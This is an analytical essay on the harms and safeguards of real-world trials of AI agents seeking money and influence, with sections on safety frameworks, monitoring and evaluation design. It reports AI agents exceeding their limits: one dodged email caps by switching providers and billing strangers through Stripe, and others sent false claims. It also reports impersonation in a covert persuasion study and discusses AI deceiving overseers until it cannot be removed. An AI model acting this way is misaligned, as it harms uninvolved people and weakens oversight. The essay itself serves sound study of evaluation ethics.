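Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI agents $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." By the time it published the results in September 2026, the agents had sent 2,797 emails, billed strangers $12,431 and earned nothing from customers. Trials like this can harm people who never agreed to take part. Assessors can prevent much of the harm, but most safeguards also remove part of what the trial was meant to measure.

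### Bills for work nobody ordered

Most of the invoices came from one agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It set up a service that checks public software projects for faults and emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it paid for a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. It then worked out that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, so the limits would not apply. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action".

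Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, found the same way around its email limit and sent $81 in invoices. It had also started a CV-writing service and collected hundreds of email addresses from an online thread where people look for work. One job seeker complained publicly that the service was emailing about three times a day.

Bottleneck Labs learned of the problem when people who had received the emails wrote to complain. It then stopped the Qwen agent and cancelled the invoices. It also stopped the Grok agent and disabled the email accounts. Nobody had paid, but people had spent time working out whether they owed $599.

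The company had good reason to expect spam. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent had 24 hours to promote a phone app called GutCheck. The agent spammed people who had tested the app and paid other testers to buy a subscription. The company wrote afterwards that giving the agent an email address might have been a mistake, but it gave one to all seven agents in the next trial.

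That earlier agent also emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, asking to promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed, and when an anti-bot check kept the agent out, he agreed to post the message himself. This is better evidence of an agent's ability to win help than most persuasion experiments provide, because nobody had paid him to listen. But the agent got this help by emailing strangers, which annoyed many of the others it contacted.

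### Thank-you notes from AI Village

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run AI agents in public since April 2025, each with its own computer and email account. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained false statements. One charity, Heifer International, had declined to use a tool the agents had built, but later emails claimed that it had approved the tool and was using it around the world. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

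On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and thanked him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of such emails to well-known programmers, and at least two others complained.

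In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) objects that AI Village wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thinks a human should always decide whether to contact a stranger. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that researchers need to give agents email to see how well the agents can run a shop or organise an event. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but accepted that the team should have acted sooner.

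The AI Village team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Agents now need approval before they contact a new person, and the team grants it only if the message would substantially benefit the recipient. The team added this rule because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be, or didn't consider it at all. This finding is useful because an AI that misjudges what strangers want will find it harder to win allies.

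### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to avoid a weakness of most persuasion experiments, in which participants are paid and know they are being watched. For four months from November 2024, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Neither the users nor the forum's volunteer moderators knew about the experiment.

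The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of the AI's comments earned a delta when it saw only the user's post, compared with 3% of comments by people. For some versions of the AI, another model used the user's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. With those guesses, 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta. This profiling was one of the most criticised parts of the study, but its apparent benefit was well within the margin of error. The draft also reports that no user suggested an AI had written the comments.

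The success rates are less certain than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticises the study for not controlling for deleted posts or for other bots and trolls on the forum.

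One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers* quotes the researchers' instructions for profiling users, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

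The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke both the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation. Pursuit adds that they began personalising the arguments without asking the committee to approve the change.

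The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

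The university at first said the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

### What kinds of harm can a trial do?

The most direct harm is to people who never consented to the test. They may lose time or money, worry about a false bill, or confide in an AI posing as a fellow survivor. Researchers may also collect their personal data. Swissinfo reported that an official considering an investigation of the Reddit study was concerned about possible breaches of data protection law.

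A trial can also damage trust in a platform or institution. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if its members suspected one another of being bots. The writer Robin Sloan similarly complains that AI-written promotional emails make it harder for sincere people to get a reply. The harm is spread over everyone who uses email, so no single victim has much reason to object. A bank that catches one fraudulent AI-run company might become stricter with every new business.

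Publishing the results can show others how to cause the same harm. Bottleneck Labs put its agents' full records online, so a spammer can read how the Qwen agent got around its email limits. Email and payment companies can also read the records and fix the weakness. The researchers behind the App Store trial could limit this risk by warning Apple first, because Apple controls the store. An assessor who found a way to mislead small lenders would need to warn far more people, and some might have no quick remedy.

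Finally, an agent may still have real money, employees or followers when a test ends. If the assessor leaves it running unattended, someone else has to deal with whatever it does next. But switching it off can hurt people too. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o felt they were losing something, and an employee of an AI-run café could lose her job when the trial ends.

Sandboxed tests reduce these risks but do not remove them, since agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached outside systems in July 2026.

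### When success is the event people fear

If an AI fully succeeded in a real-world test of gaining power, the test would cause the harm it was meant to help prevent. An assessor can reset a cyber range after a successful attack, but she can't undo power over real people in the same way. Suppose she wants to know whether an AI bookkeeping company could become so important to a town that nobody could shut it down. If she can still close the company at the end of the trial, the AI has not gained that much power. If she can't, the trial has shown that the AI can gain that power by letting it do so in a real town.

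This problem applies only to the most serious forms of influence. An AI that earns $500 or persuades a shopkeeper to recommend it has not become dangerous, so an assessor can safely measure many achievements of that size. But the assessor must then judge whether the AI could go much further, which early results predict poorly.

Stopping the trial in time is also difficult, because no obvious line separates a business with 20 clients from one with 200 or 2,000. As the business grows, the results become more interesting and closing it becomes more painful. The assessor should therefore set a limit before the trial begins, when she has no staff to dismiss or profits to give up.

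Good behaviour up to that limit would be only partly reassuring, because an AI that wanted lasting power and knew people could still remove it would have a reason to treat them well until they could no longer do so.

### Consent, deception and bystanders

Research on people normally requires informed consent, meaning that participants know what the study involves and are free to refuse. American federal rules, however, let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. The Zurich researchers' defence resembles this exception, but the claim of minimal risk is weak. A research ethics specialist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) thought the trauma therapist persona would probably have ruled out a low-risk classification.

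The same specialist argued that the researchers should have asked the moderators for permission, just as they would need permission from the head of a school before studying its pupils. Moderators can't consent on behalf of every user, but they could have refused, set limits or told users that some kind of research was taking place. The forum's moderators say they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

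Researchers can test hidden persuasion on people who have agreed to be studied, because some deception is compatible with consent. In the eight-week study of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about. A monitoring system alerted the team immediately to unsafe conversations. The drawback was that participants knew they were in a study and were earning money from it, which the Zurich researchers had wanted to avoid.

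Consent is harder to arrange when a trial affects bystanders. Researchers testing an AI-run shop can ask its employees to take part, but they can't ask every rival that might lose trade. Requiring a consent form from everyone who buys a drink would be excessive, since customers choose to buy and get what they pay for. Someone billed for work he never ordered has made no such choice. The difficult cases fall in between, such as a job applicant who chooses to apply but may not know that her manager would be an AI, and would probably want to know.

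Private companies may face no outside ethics review, because American federal rules on human research generally do not cover studies a company funds itself, unless they involve products such as medicines. Some companies set up their own boards. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

Those researchers considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured minor substitutes for serious harm. For example, participants risked a small bonus on a fictitious investment instead of their savings. At the end, everyone watched a video, read an explanation of what had been false and took a required quiz on it. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that small harms to individuals could add up to large ones across a society, which makes the small effects worth measuring for their own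 sake.

A stand-in is useful only if people respond to it much as they would to the real thing. Risking a bonus on an AI's advice is a smaller version of risking savings, although people may be far more careful with their savings. A bank's ten years of trust in a company, or a board's decision to give an AI control of a business, is harder to reproduce on a small scale.

### What each safeguard costs

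An assessor can limit the harm from a real trial in several ways, but each makes the trial less like the situation she wants to know about.

| Safeguard | Main harm it limits | What the trial can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Large losses | What the AI could do with more money, including reinvested profits |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Deception | How well the AI would do if it hid what it was |
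| Live monitoring, with power to block actions | Harmful messages and purchases | What the AI would achieve on its own judgment |
| Stopping rule | Harm that continues or grows | What would have happened next |
| Human principal who is liable for debts and damage | Unpaid wages, bills and compensation | Whether people would deal with the AI without that guarantee |
| Return of assets at the end | An agent left with money or accounts | Whether the AI could keep what it had gained |
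| Ban on cold outreach | Spam | Whether the AI could find customers by contacting strangers, as many new firms do |

Spending caps do little to limit what an agent asks of other people. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used only about $360 of their starting money but sent invoices for more than 34 times as much. An assessor would also need to cap messages and bills, and to enforce the caps outside the agent's control. Otherwise an agent can switch to another provider, as Qwen did. Willison makes the same point about AI Village, whose agents could have signed up for free email elsewhere if the organisers had closed their accounts. A tightly restricted computer would prevent this but would also hide unexpected ways of gaining influence, which are among the most useful things a real trial could reveal.

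Telling people they are dealing with an AI prevents deception, but they may still be annoyed. Pike was furious about the email he received, even though it clearly stated that it came from an AI. If an AI wins a client who knows what it is, that is strong evidence of its ability, but if nobody will deal with it openly, the assessor still doesn't know how well it would do if it hid that it was an AI.

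A weaker rule would let the AI stay silent about being an AI unless someone asks. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published a message from a self-described Claude agent whose operator had forbidden it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. This rule keeps the test closer to what it was meant to measure, but it doesn't protect people who don't think to ask.

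Monitoring works only if someone is watching at the time and knows what to look for. Bottleneck Labs' software recorded every message its agents wrote, yet the company acted only after strangers complained. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it and still approved comments falsely claiming that the writer had survived rape. Reviewers need written rules about what to block, preferably agreed with someone outside the project.

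Kapoor and colleagues recommend holding rehearsals first, watching agents in real time, and documenting every intervention. If the assessor keeps a record of the messages she blocks, she can still see what the AI tried to do and loses only the recipient's response.

Stopping rules end the most informative runs early. Suppose a trial ends when an AI reaches 100 clients, and one AI gets there in three months while another takes five. The assessor learns which was faster, but not which would have kept its clients or reached 1,000. If a trial instead stops at the first serious lie, she can't tell whether the lie would have benefited the AI.

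If a person or organization is legally liable for what an AI does, people it harms have someone to pursue. The AI Village emails carried the name of Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw complaints directed at Anthropic, which had not run the experiment. Including a responsible person's name and address in each message would have helped. But having someone guarantee the AI's obligations changes the test, as it did at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop.

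When a test ends, an assessor can take away an AI's assets more easily than its followers. She can close a bank account in a day, but she can't make customers forget a seller they like or retract all their recommendations. A rule that the AI loses everything at the end can also change its behaviour from the first day, because an AI that knows the rule may see little point in building anything that lasts.

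These safeguards make failure harder to interpret. An AI that can't email strangers, must identify itself and must wait for approval might fail where an unrestricted one would succeed. Success under the same conditions is more impressive, unless the people who approved the AI's actions did the work for it.

### Would it happen anyway?

The main argument for real trials is that they give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues say that governments and institutions need time to prepare for what agents will soon be able to do, and that sandboxed benchmarks can miss these abilities. *My pitch for the AI Village* argues that the public and scientists probably benefit from seeing what agents can do and how they tend to behave, but concedes that such projects may add to the hype around AI.

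Supporters can also say that companies and hobbyists are already running the same experiment with less observation. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes a commercial service called iLands whose agents do useless tasks and then beg strangers for money. The agent that wrote to Schneier had $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Such operators have little reason to publish a full account of what went wrong, but anyone can download the records of Bottleneck Labs' agents.

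The fact that other people already send spam doesn't justify assessors sending more. If agents are already contacting the public, assessors could learn a lot by collecting the messages, interviewing recipients and asking the platforms for their records, without exposing anyone new to harm. The main weakness of this approach is that the evidence comes after the public starts using a model, which is too late for a developer deciding whether to release it. Platforms may also refuse to share their records. The case for a new trial is therefore strongest when the model is unreleased and existing deployments can't answer the question.

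Kapoor and colleagues want AI developers to promise not to act against outside evaluators whose tests break the developers' terms of service. This legal protection would help evaluators examine a developer's model, but it would not exempt them from Reddit's rules or give them permission to bill a stranger.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Reddit study but defend the kind of research their title describes. One way to judge whether a trial is acceptable is to ask whether the finding required the harm. If a person had held back the invoices, Bottleneck Labs would still have learned that Qwen was willing to bill strangers. Sending them could reveal only whether people pay false bills, which was not worth finding out this way. The Zurich researchers could have tested whether AI arguments change minds without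 the profiling and invented traumas, and they could have asked the moderators first.

The App Store trial comes much closer to this standard. Apple's reviewers had not agreed to take part, but reviewing apps is their job, and the trial added only one harmless app to their queue.

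## What can assessors measure instead, and how should they use it?

An assessor can test the separate skills involved in gaining influence, compare an AI with people given the same budget, run trials with counterparties who have agreed to take part, ask experts for forecasts, and monitor agents already in use. Even together, these methods cannot show that an AI is unable to gain institutional influence. Developers therefore also need a rule for what to do when they cannot rule this ability out, and their published safety frameworks provide only parts of one.

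### What safety frameworks ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on dangerous abilities, and lists capability thresholds among their shared features. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold for institutional influence as a whole, though both cover parts of it.

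| Framework | Gaining resources | Acting autonomously | Manipulating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Part of a research category, with no threshold | A research category, with no threshold | Left out |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An example in the highest loss-of-control tier | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Covered, but without tiers |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | No level | A level for stealth and situational awareness | One exploratory level |

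OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Measurable" means tests can closely track the potential for that harm. Nobody can test well for institutional influence, which is partly why the framework gives this kind of risk the least attention.

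That framework's closest match is a research category called autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers an AI that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep growing, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. An AI that built its position entirely through lawful trade would not fit this definition. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because the risks did not meet its criteria, and argued that many of them need societal solutions.

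OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code asks developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers, and one example in the highest tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But the numerical test in the framework's definition of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that gains influence through thousands of small contracts may never cause an incident that large.

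Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory level for models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations substantially enough that they could cause severe harm. It treats this as a risk that people will misuse the model. A separate level covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses manipulation and loss of control in separate chapters. An AI that wins loyal customers by doing good work, in full view of its owner, could stay below both of the framework's levels.

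Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2025, had a similar gap. It set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, but not for gaining money or allies.

These documents change often. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, it promised to revise that framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The planned changes concern safeguards during training and the abilities of future models, so they may or may not cover money and allies.

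### Five partial measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of component skills | Whether the AI can do separate tasks, such as writing a loan application | Whether real people agree, and whether the AI can join the tasks together | Expert time to build the tasks, but little per run |
| Comparison with people on the same budget | How hard the task is | Advantages that only people or only AIs have | Starting money and wages for each person |
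| Staged trials with consenting counterparties | Real choices with small stakes | People who would never take part, and large stakes | Months of work and payments to participants |
| Expert forecasts | Knowledge of how banks and other institutions behave | Reactions that nobody has seen yet | A few days of experts' time |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | What happens over months and at full scale | Unreleased models, and dealings nobody records | Computing power and loss of privacy |

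RepliBench, a component test that AISI published in 2025, splits autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems, running the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The models tested had difficulty with the identity checks that companies run on their customers.

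That result is too old to provide much evidence about current models. It still shows assessors where to look, because identity checks are an obstacle that institutions control. If later models pass these checks, banks and cloud companies have a specific reason to strengthen them. But RepliBench concerns the resources a copied model needs in order to keep running, and an AI could pass every task without having any customers or allies.

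Component tests are also hard to generalise from. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found that most use a sandbox. They ranked twelve models on four of the benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10, no more than unrelated rankings would produce.

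The four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, so their results did not have to agree. A model that refuses harmful requests may still follow instructions hidden in a web page. The benchmarks also test behaviour more than ability. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one score as a measure of a model's general safety, or assume that a model that does badly at negotiation will also do badly at finding clients.

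Simulated-business tests are component tests too, and they often don't show how well a person would have done. An assessor could give 15 people the same $1,000 and 77 hours that Andon Labs gave its agents. Even if three of the people made a profit, when none of the agents' 15 businesses did, the assessor would need more people or a longer trial to be confident that people do better. If people and AIs were equally likely to succeed and three of the 30 businesses made a profit, all three would belong to people about 11% of the time.

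She would also have to decide what "the same budget" means, because people bring a name, a credit history and friends who might become customers, while an AI can write at any hour and read a thousand websites in a few hours. One solution is to compare two groups of people. The first would work under their own names, and the second would have only what the AI has: a browser, an email account, and a company that somebody else signed for. If the first group did much better, the difference would give a rough idea of how much a human identity helps in that business.

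An AI that scores worse than people could still be harmful. For example, one whose business earns half as much as a typical shopkeeper's could make a lot of money if it can start a thousand more like it.

Staged trials come closer to measuring an AI's ability to gain money, allies and legal standing because the people it deals with can refuse. An assessor could adapt the design of the manipulation studies by Google DeepMind (2026), in which participants made real choices and learned the full purpose afterwards. For example, she could give loan officers a real fund of $50,000 to lend and pay them a bonus that depends on repayment, so they would earn less if they trusted a bad applicant.

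But a bank that joins such a study is probably more open to AI-run companies than one that declines, and its staff know that the assessor will cover the losses. The trial would show how loan officers judge an AI's application when the stakes are modest, but not how a bank's head office would respond to ten thousand such applications.

Forecasts can cover events that are too slow or too dangerous to stage in a test. Each question needs a deadline and a clear outcome, as in "Will a bank lend at least $50,000 before 2028 to a company that it knows is run by an AI?" Assessors should ask loan officers, company registrars and fraud investigators in addition to AI researchers, because most AI researchers know little about how a bank reviews an application.

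An assessor can score the forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave the loan a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. After a few dozen questions, the assessor can give more weight to the forecasters with the best records.

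Forecasters have sometimes been right about AI-run businesses, as Andon Labs' founders were when they doubted Luna's forecast of an early profit. But forecasts about AI can also be badly wrong, as Cotra admitted in an essay about underestimating it again. Forecasts about institutions may also stop being accurate if, for example, a bank reads them and changes its policy.

### Watching the agents already at work

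Monitoring is the only one of the five measures that can follow influence for years without the assessor staging anything. The assessor would want to count the accounts that agents control, the revenue they receive, the people they hire, and the incidents they cause. Banks have records of the accounts, and payment companies have records of much of the revenue. Tax records list employers but usually don't show whether an AI chose the staff. The developer sees what its model wrote but may not know whether anyone paid.

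Some of the most detailed public figures on money and employment from 2026 still come from experiments such as Andon Labs' shop and online businesses, and they cover only a handful of agents. Developers report more on incidents, but Anthropic, for example, searched its transcripts for break-ins, not for companies that Claude was running.

OpenAI gives the clearest account of such monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

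This monitoring covers training and testing with tools, and all tool use by Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An AI bookkeeper that wins its clients honestly and slowly becomes hard to replace would do none of those things. Its developer would need a different kind of alert, based on totals over months: how many clients depend on one agent, how much money it controls, and how many contracts would be expensive to end.

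Such alerts would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 business agents is building influence in a way that ought to worry its developer, and the monitor flags 90% of those agents and 1% of the rest. Among a million agents, it would flag 90 of the 100 worrying ones and 9,999 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. People would have to investigate more than 10,000 businesses and read their clients' private accounts.

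A less intrusive option is for banks and payment companies to report totals each quarter, showing how many accounts AI agents operate and how much money passes through them, without naming anyone. If the amount doubled every quarter, regulators would have reason to look more closely even if no single business stood out. The totals would leave out agents whose owners didn't disclose them, which are the ones an assessor most wants to find.

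### Five steps at 50%

It is tempting to combine component scores into one probability. Suppose an AI bookkeeper has to complete five steps: persuade somebody to register a company for it, get a bank account, win ten clients, hire an assistant and obtain a loan. An assessor tests each step separately and the AI succeeds half the time at each. If the steps are independent and the AI gets one try at each, its chance of completing all five is

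0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Now give it three independent tries at each step. Its chance of passing any one step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and its chance of completing all five becomes

0.875⁵ ≈ 51%

With the same five test scores, an assessor could change an estimate from "very unlikely" to "about even" after learning only how many tries the AI gets.

Even knowing the number of tries isn't enough to estimate the AI's chance of success, because a second try with a real institution is rarely like the first. A bank that turns down an application keeps a record of it, and a shopkeeper who has said no twice may stop reading the emails. If each refusal halves the chance of success on the next try, from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%, an AI with three tries per step passes a step 67% of the time and completes all five steps only 14% of the time.

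The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If half of all towns are comfortable with AI-run firms, giving each step an 80% chance of success, and the other half are wary, giving each step a 20% chance, the average at each step is still 50%. But the chance of passing all five on the first try is now about 16%, five times the original figure, because an AI that passes one step is probably in a town where the others are easier too. With three tries at each step, the chance of passing all five hardly changes, falling from 51% to 49%.

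Other routes can matter more than either adjustment. An AI that finds the owner of an existing bookkeeping firm and wins her trust already has a company, a bank account, clients and staff. It needs only her consent and the loan. If each has a 50% chance, this route succeeds 25% of the time. An AI that could try both routes once, independently, would have a 27% chance overall, not the 3% that an assessor would estimate from the original five steps alone.

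Finally, assessors usually start each component test with no record of earlier actions. In real life, an AI on the fourth step still has to deal with what it did in the first three, including any false birth date it put on the bank form.

Component scores are more useful for finding the step that stops an AI than for calculating its chance of success. If the AI fails the bank's identity check every time, the assessor can look for a route that avoids the check, such as working through an owner who already has an account. If she finds one, she can test it next, and if no such route exists, the check is an obstacle worth protecting.

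### A trial with forty shops

Kapoor and colleagues end their paper on open-world evaluations with six recommendations they call preliminary. They found that almost every earlier trial of this kind lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside ability.

Their advice is easiest to judge in a particular trial. Suppose an assessor recruits 40 small shops that need a bookkeeper. Over six months, several new firms make them offers. Some firms are run by an AI and some by people, and each discloses which. The assessor gives every shop $600 to spend on any of the firms or keep, at a cost of up to $24,000. Each firm starts with $1,000. A qualified accountant checks every tax return before the shop files it.

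1. State what the trial measures and what success would mean. Here it is the ability to win and keep paying clients among shops willing to hear from an AI. Ten clients after six months would be evidence of that, but not of an ability to get a loan. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a program called a C compiler, which Anthropic's agents wrote. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent engineer would produce. They were judging two different abilities.

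2. Allow people to clear incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they do it. Someone might restart the AI's software after a crash. In the App Store trial, the researchers blamed one such crash on the infrastructure, not the agent, and acknowledged that this was a judgement call. If the accountant in the bookkeeping trial talks a doubtful shopkeeper into staying, that help is not incidental, because keeping clients is what the trial measures.

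3. Analyse the logs closely and publish them. Other researchers can't repeat the same six months with the same shops, but they can check the assessor's claims and look for things she missed. She would have to remove the shops' financial details first and get their permission at the start.

4. Monitor the AI as it works, for example with a second AI that flags problems. It could catch a false promise before a shopkeeper relies on it. Kapoor and colleagues think a monitor might have caught problems like the App Store agent's invented phone number sooner.

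5. Rehearse. The assessor's colleagues could play the shopkeepers for a week, so that a broken payment page doesn't ruin the real trial. Two rehearsals before the App Store trial uncovered several problems.

6. Report what it cost. Among the trials that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, costs ran from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty. The assessor should report computing, staff time and payments to shops separately, along with how many clients the AI had won at each level of spending. Readers can then judge whether a larger budget would have helped.

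She could add a test of loyalty at the end by offering the AI's clients money to move to an equally good firm, starting at $10 and raising the offer until they accept. If most leave for $10, the AI has customers but few allies. If many refuse $200, it may be harder to replace than its sales figures suggest. Some would refuse only because changing bookkeepers is a nuisance, so she should make the same offer to clients of the human-run firms for comparison.

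The trial would take most of a year to prepare and carry out, and would cost perhaps as much as a junior employee. A developer would learn more from it about an AI's ability to gain allies than from any sandbox. It would still not test how the AI handles hostile competitors or large loans, or what happens when thousands of copies look for clients in the same town.

### Acting without an answer

A developer that can't measure an ability could assume that the model has it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. For models that might deliberately underperform, it suggests using a conservative upper estimate of their abilities. In August 2026 it was similarly cautious with Astra, adding monitoring as soon as it decided that the model might have critical cyber abilities. By 1 September, according to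 OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evidence had convinced the company that Astra had them.

A developer that assumes the ability exists doesn't have to wait for harm to prove it. But in Astra's case better tests could settle the matter within weeks, whereas no such test is coming for institutional influence, so a temporary assumption could become permanent. The developer would also have to say how much influence it was assuming, or the same assumption would apply to a model that loses money on tungsten cubes and one that can run a bank. It is reasonable to assume that current models can run a small firm with help, but assuming that they can make themselves indispensable to a city would justify much stronger restrictions on much weaker evidence.

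A second choice is to limit what agents may own or sign, whatever their ability. Google lists limiting the actions and resources available to a model among its possible defences against misaligned systems. For a business agent, the limits might be $500 a payment, contracts of no more than 30 days, and no hiring, borrowing or guarantees without a named person's signature. Auditors can check such limits much more easily than they can measure persuasiveness. The limits also work against an AI that hides its abilities, provided the bank enforces them and the AI can't change them.

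Limits on individual agents need to be paired with a limit on their total, because ten thousand agents that may each spend $500 a day can together spend $5 million a day. Requiring a person's signature doesn't help if she signs whatever the AI gives her. An agent that must ask before every contract is also less useful, and an owner whose competitors' agents don't have to ask will want to remove the limits. Limits do little to stop an AI from gaining allies, because recommending a bookkeeper, for example, doesn't require a signature.

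The third choice is to require the developer, before it releases the model, to state and defend the assumptions behind its claim that the risk is acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart propose this, and parts of it are already in use. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use in a particular setting, when a model reaches one of Google's critical levels. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

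A developer assessing institutional influence might claim that no agent running on its model could become hard to remove without somebody noticing. The developer would then have to defend at least three assumptions: that owners keep control of the bank accounts, that payment companies would spot unusual growth, and that the trials it relies on gave the model a fair chance to succeed. It should also state what observation would disprove each assumption. For example, if an owner still had the password to the bank account but failed to replace an agent because the staff refused to work with the new one, the first assumption would need rethinking.

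The weakness is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A regulator may have no better evidence to challenge it with, and a long argument may be no more certain than a short one. Outside reviewers would help. So would an expiry date, because an argument based on a bank's current policy may be wrong within months if the policy changes.

### When a clean result misleads

Critics of evaluation regimes worry that testing gives false assurance, and the frameworks partly support this concern. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning holds only for the harms that the levels describe. No level covers gaining money, allies and legal standing together, so a model could be very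 good at this and still reach none of the levels. Customers and ministers who hear that the model "passed its safety tests" are unlikely to ask which abilities the tests left out.

Adding more tests could make an assessment more misleading. Li and colleagues found that counting the risks a set of benchmarks covers often overstates how deeply they test each one. A developer could add a simulated loan application to its tests, report a low score, and appear to have covered institutional influence. Marking institutional influence as "not assessed" would be more informative.

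If assessors stopped testing, developers would probably release the models anyway and know less about them. Successful trials have already shown that agents can get an app approved and get strangers to help them, which gives institutions some time to prepare. The danger lies mainly in how people interpret failed trials.

A developer can reduce it by treating successes and failures differently. A verified success in any of the five measures would be enough to tighten the limits on what agents may own or sign, but loosening them would take more than a failure in a sandbox or a short trial. The developer would need a record of real use under the existing limits that outsiders could inspect, and would then loosen the limits one step at a time, say from $500 a payment to $1,000.

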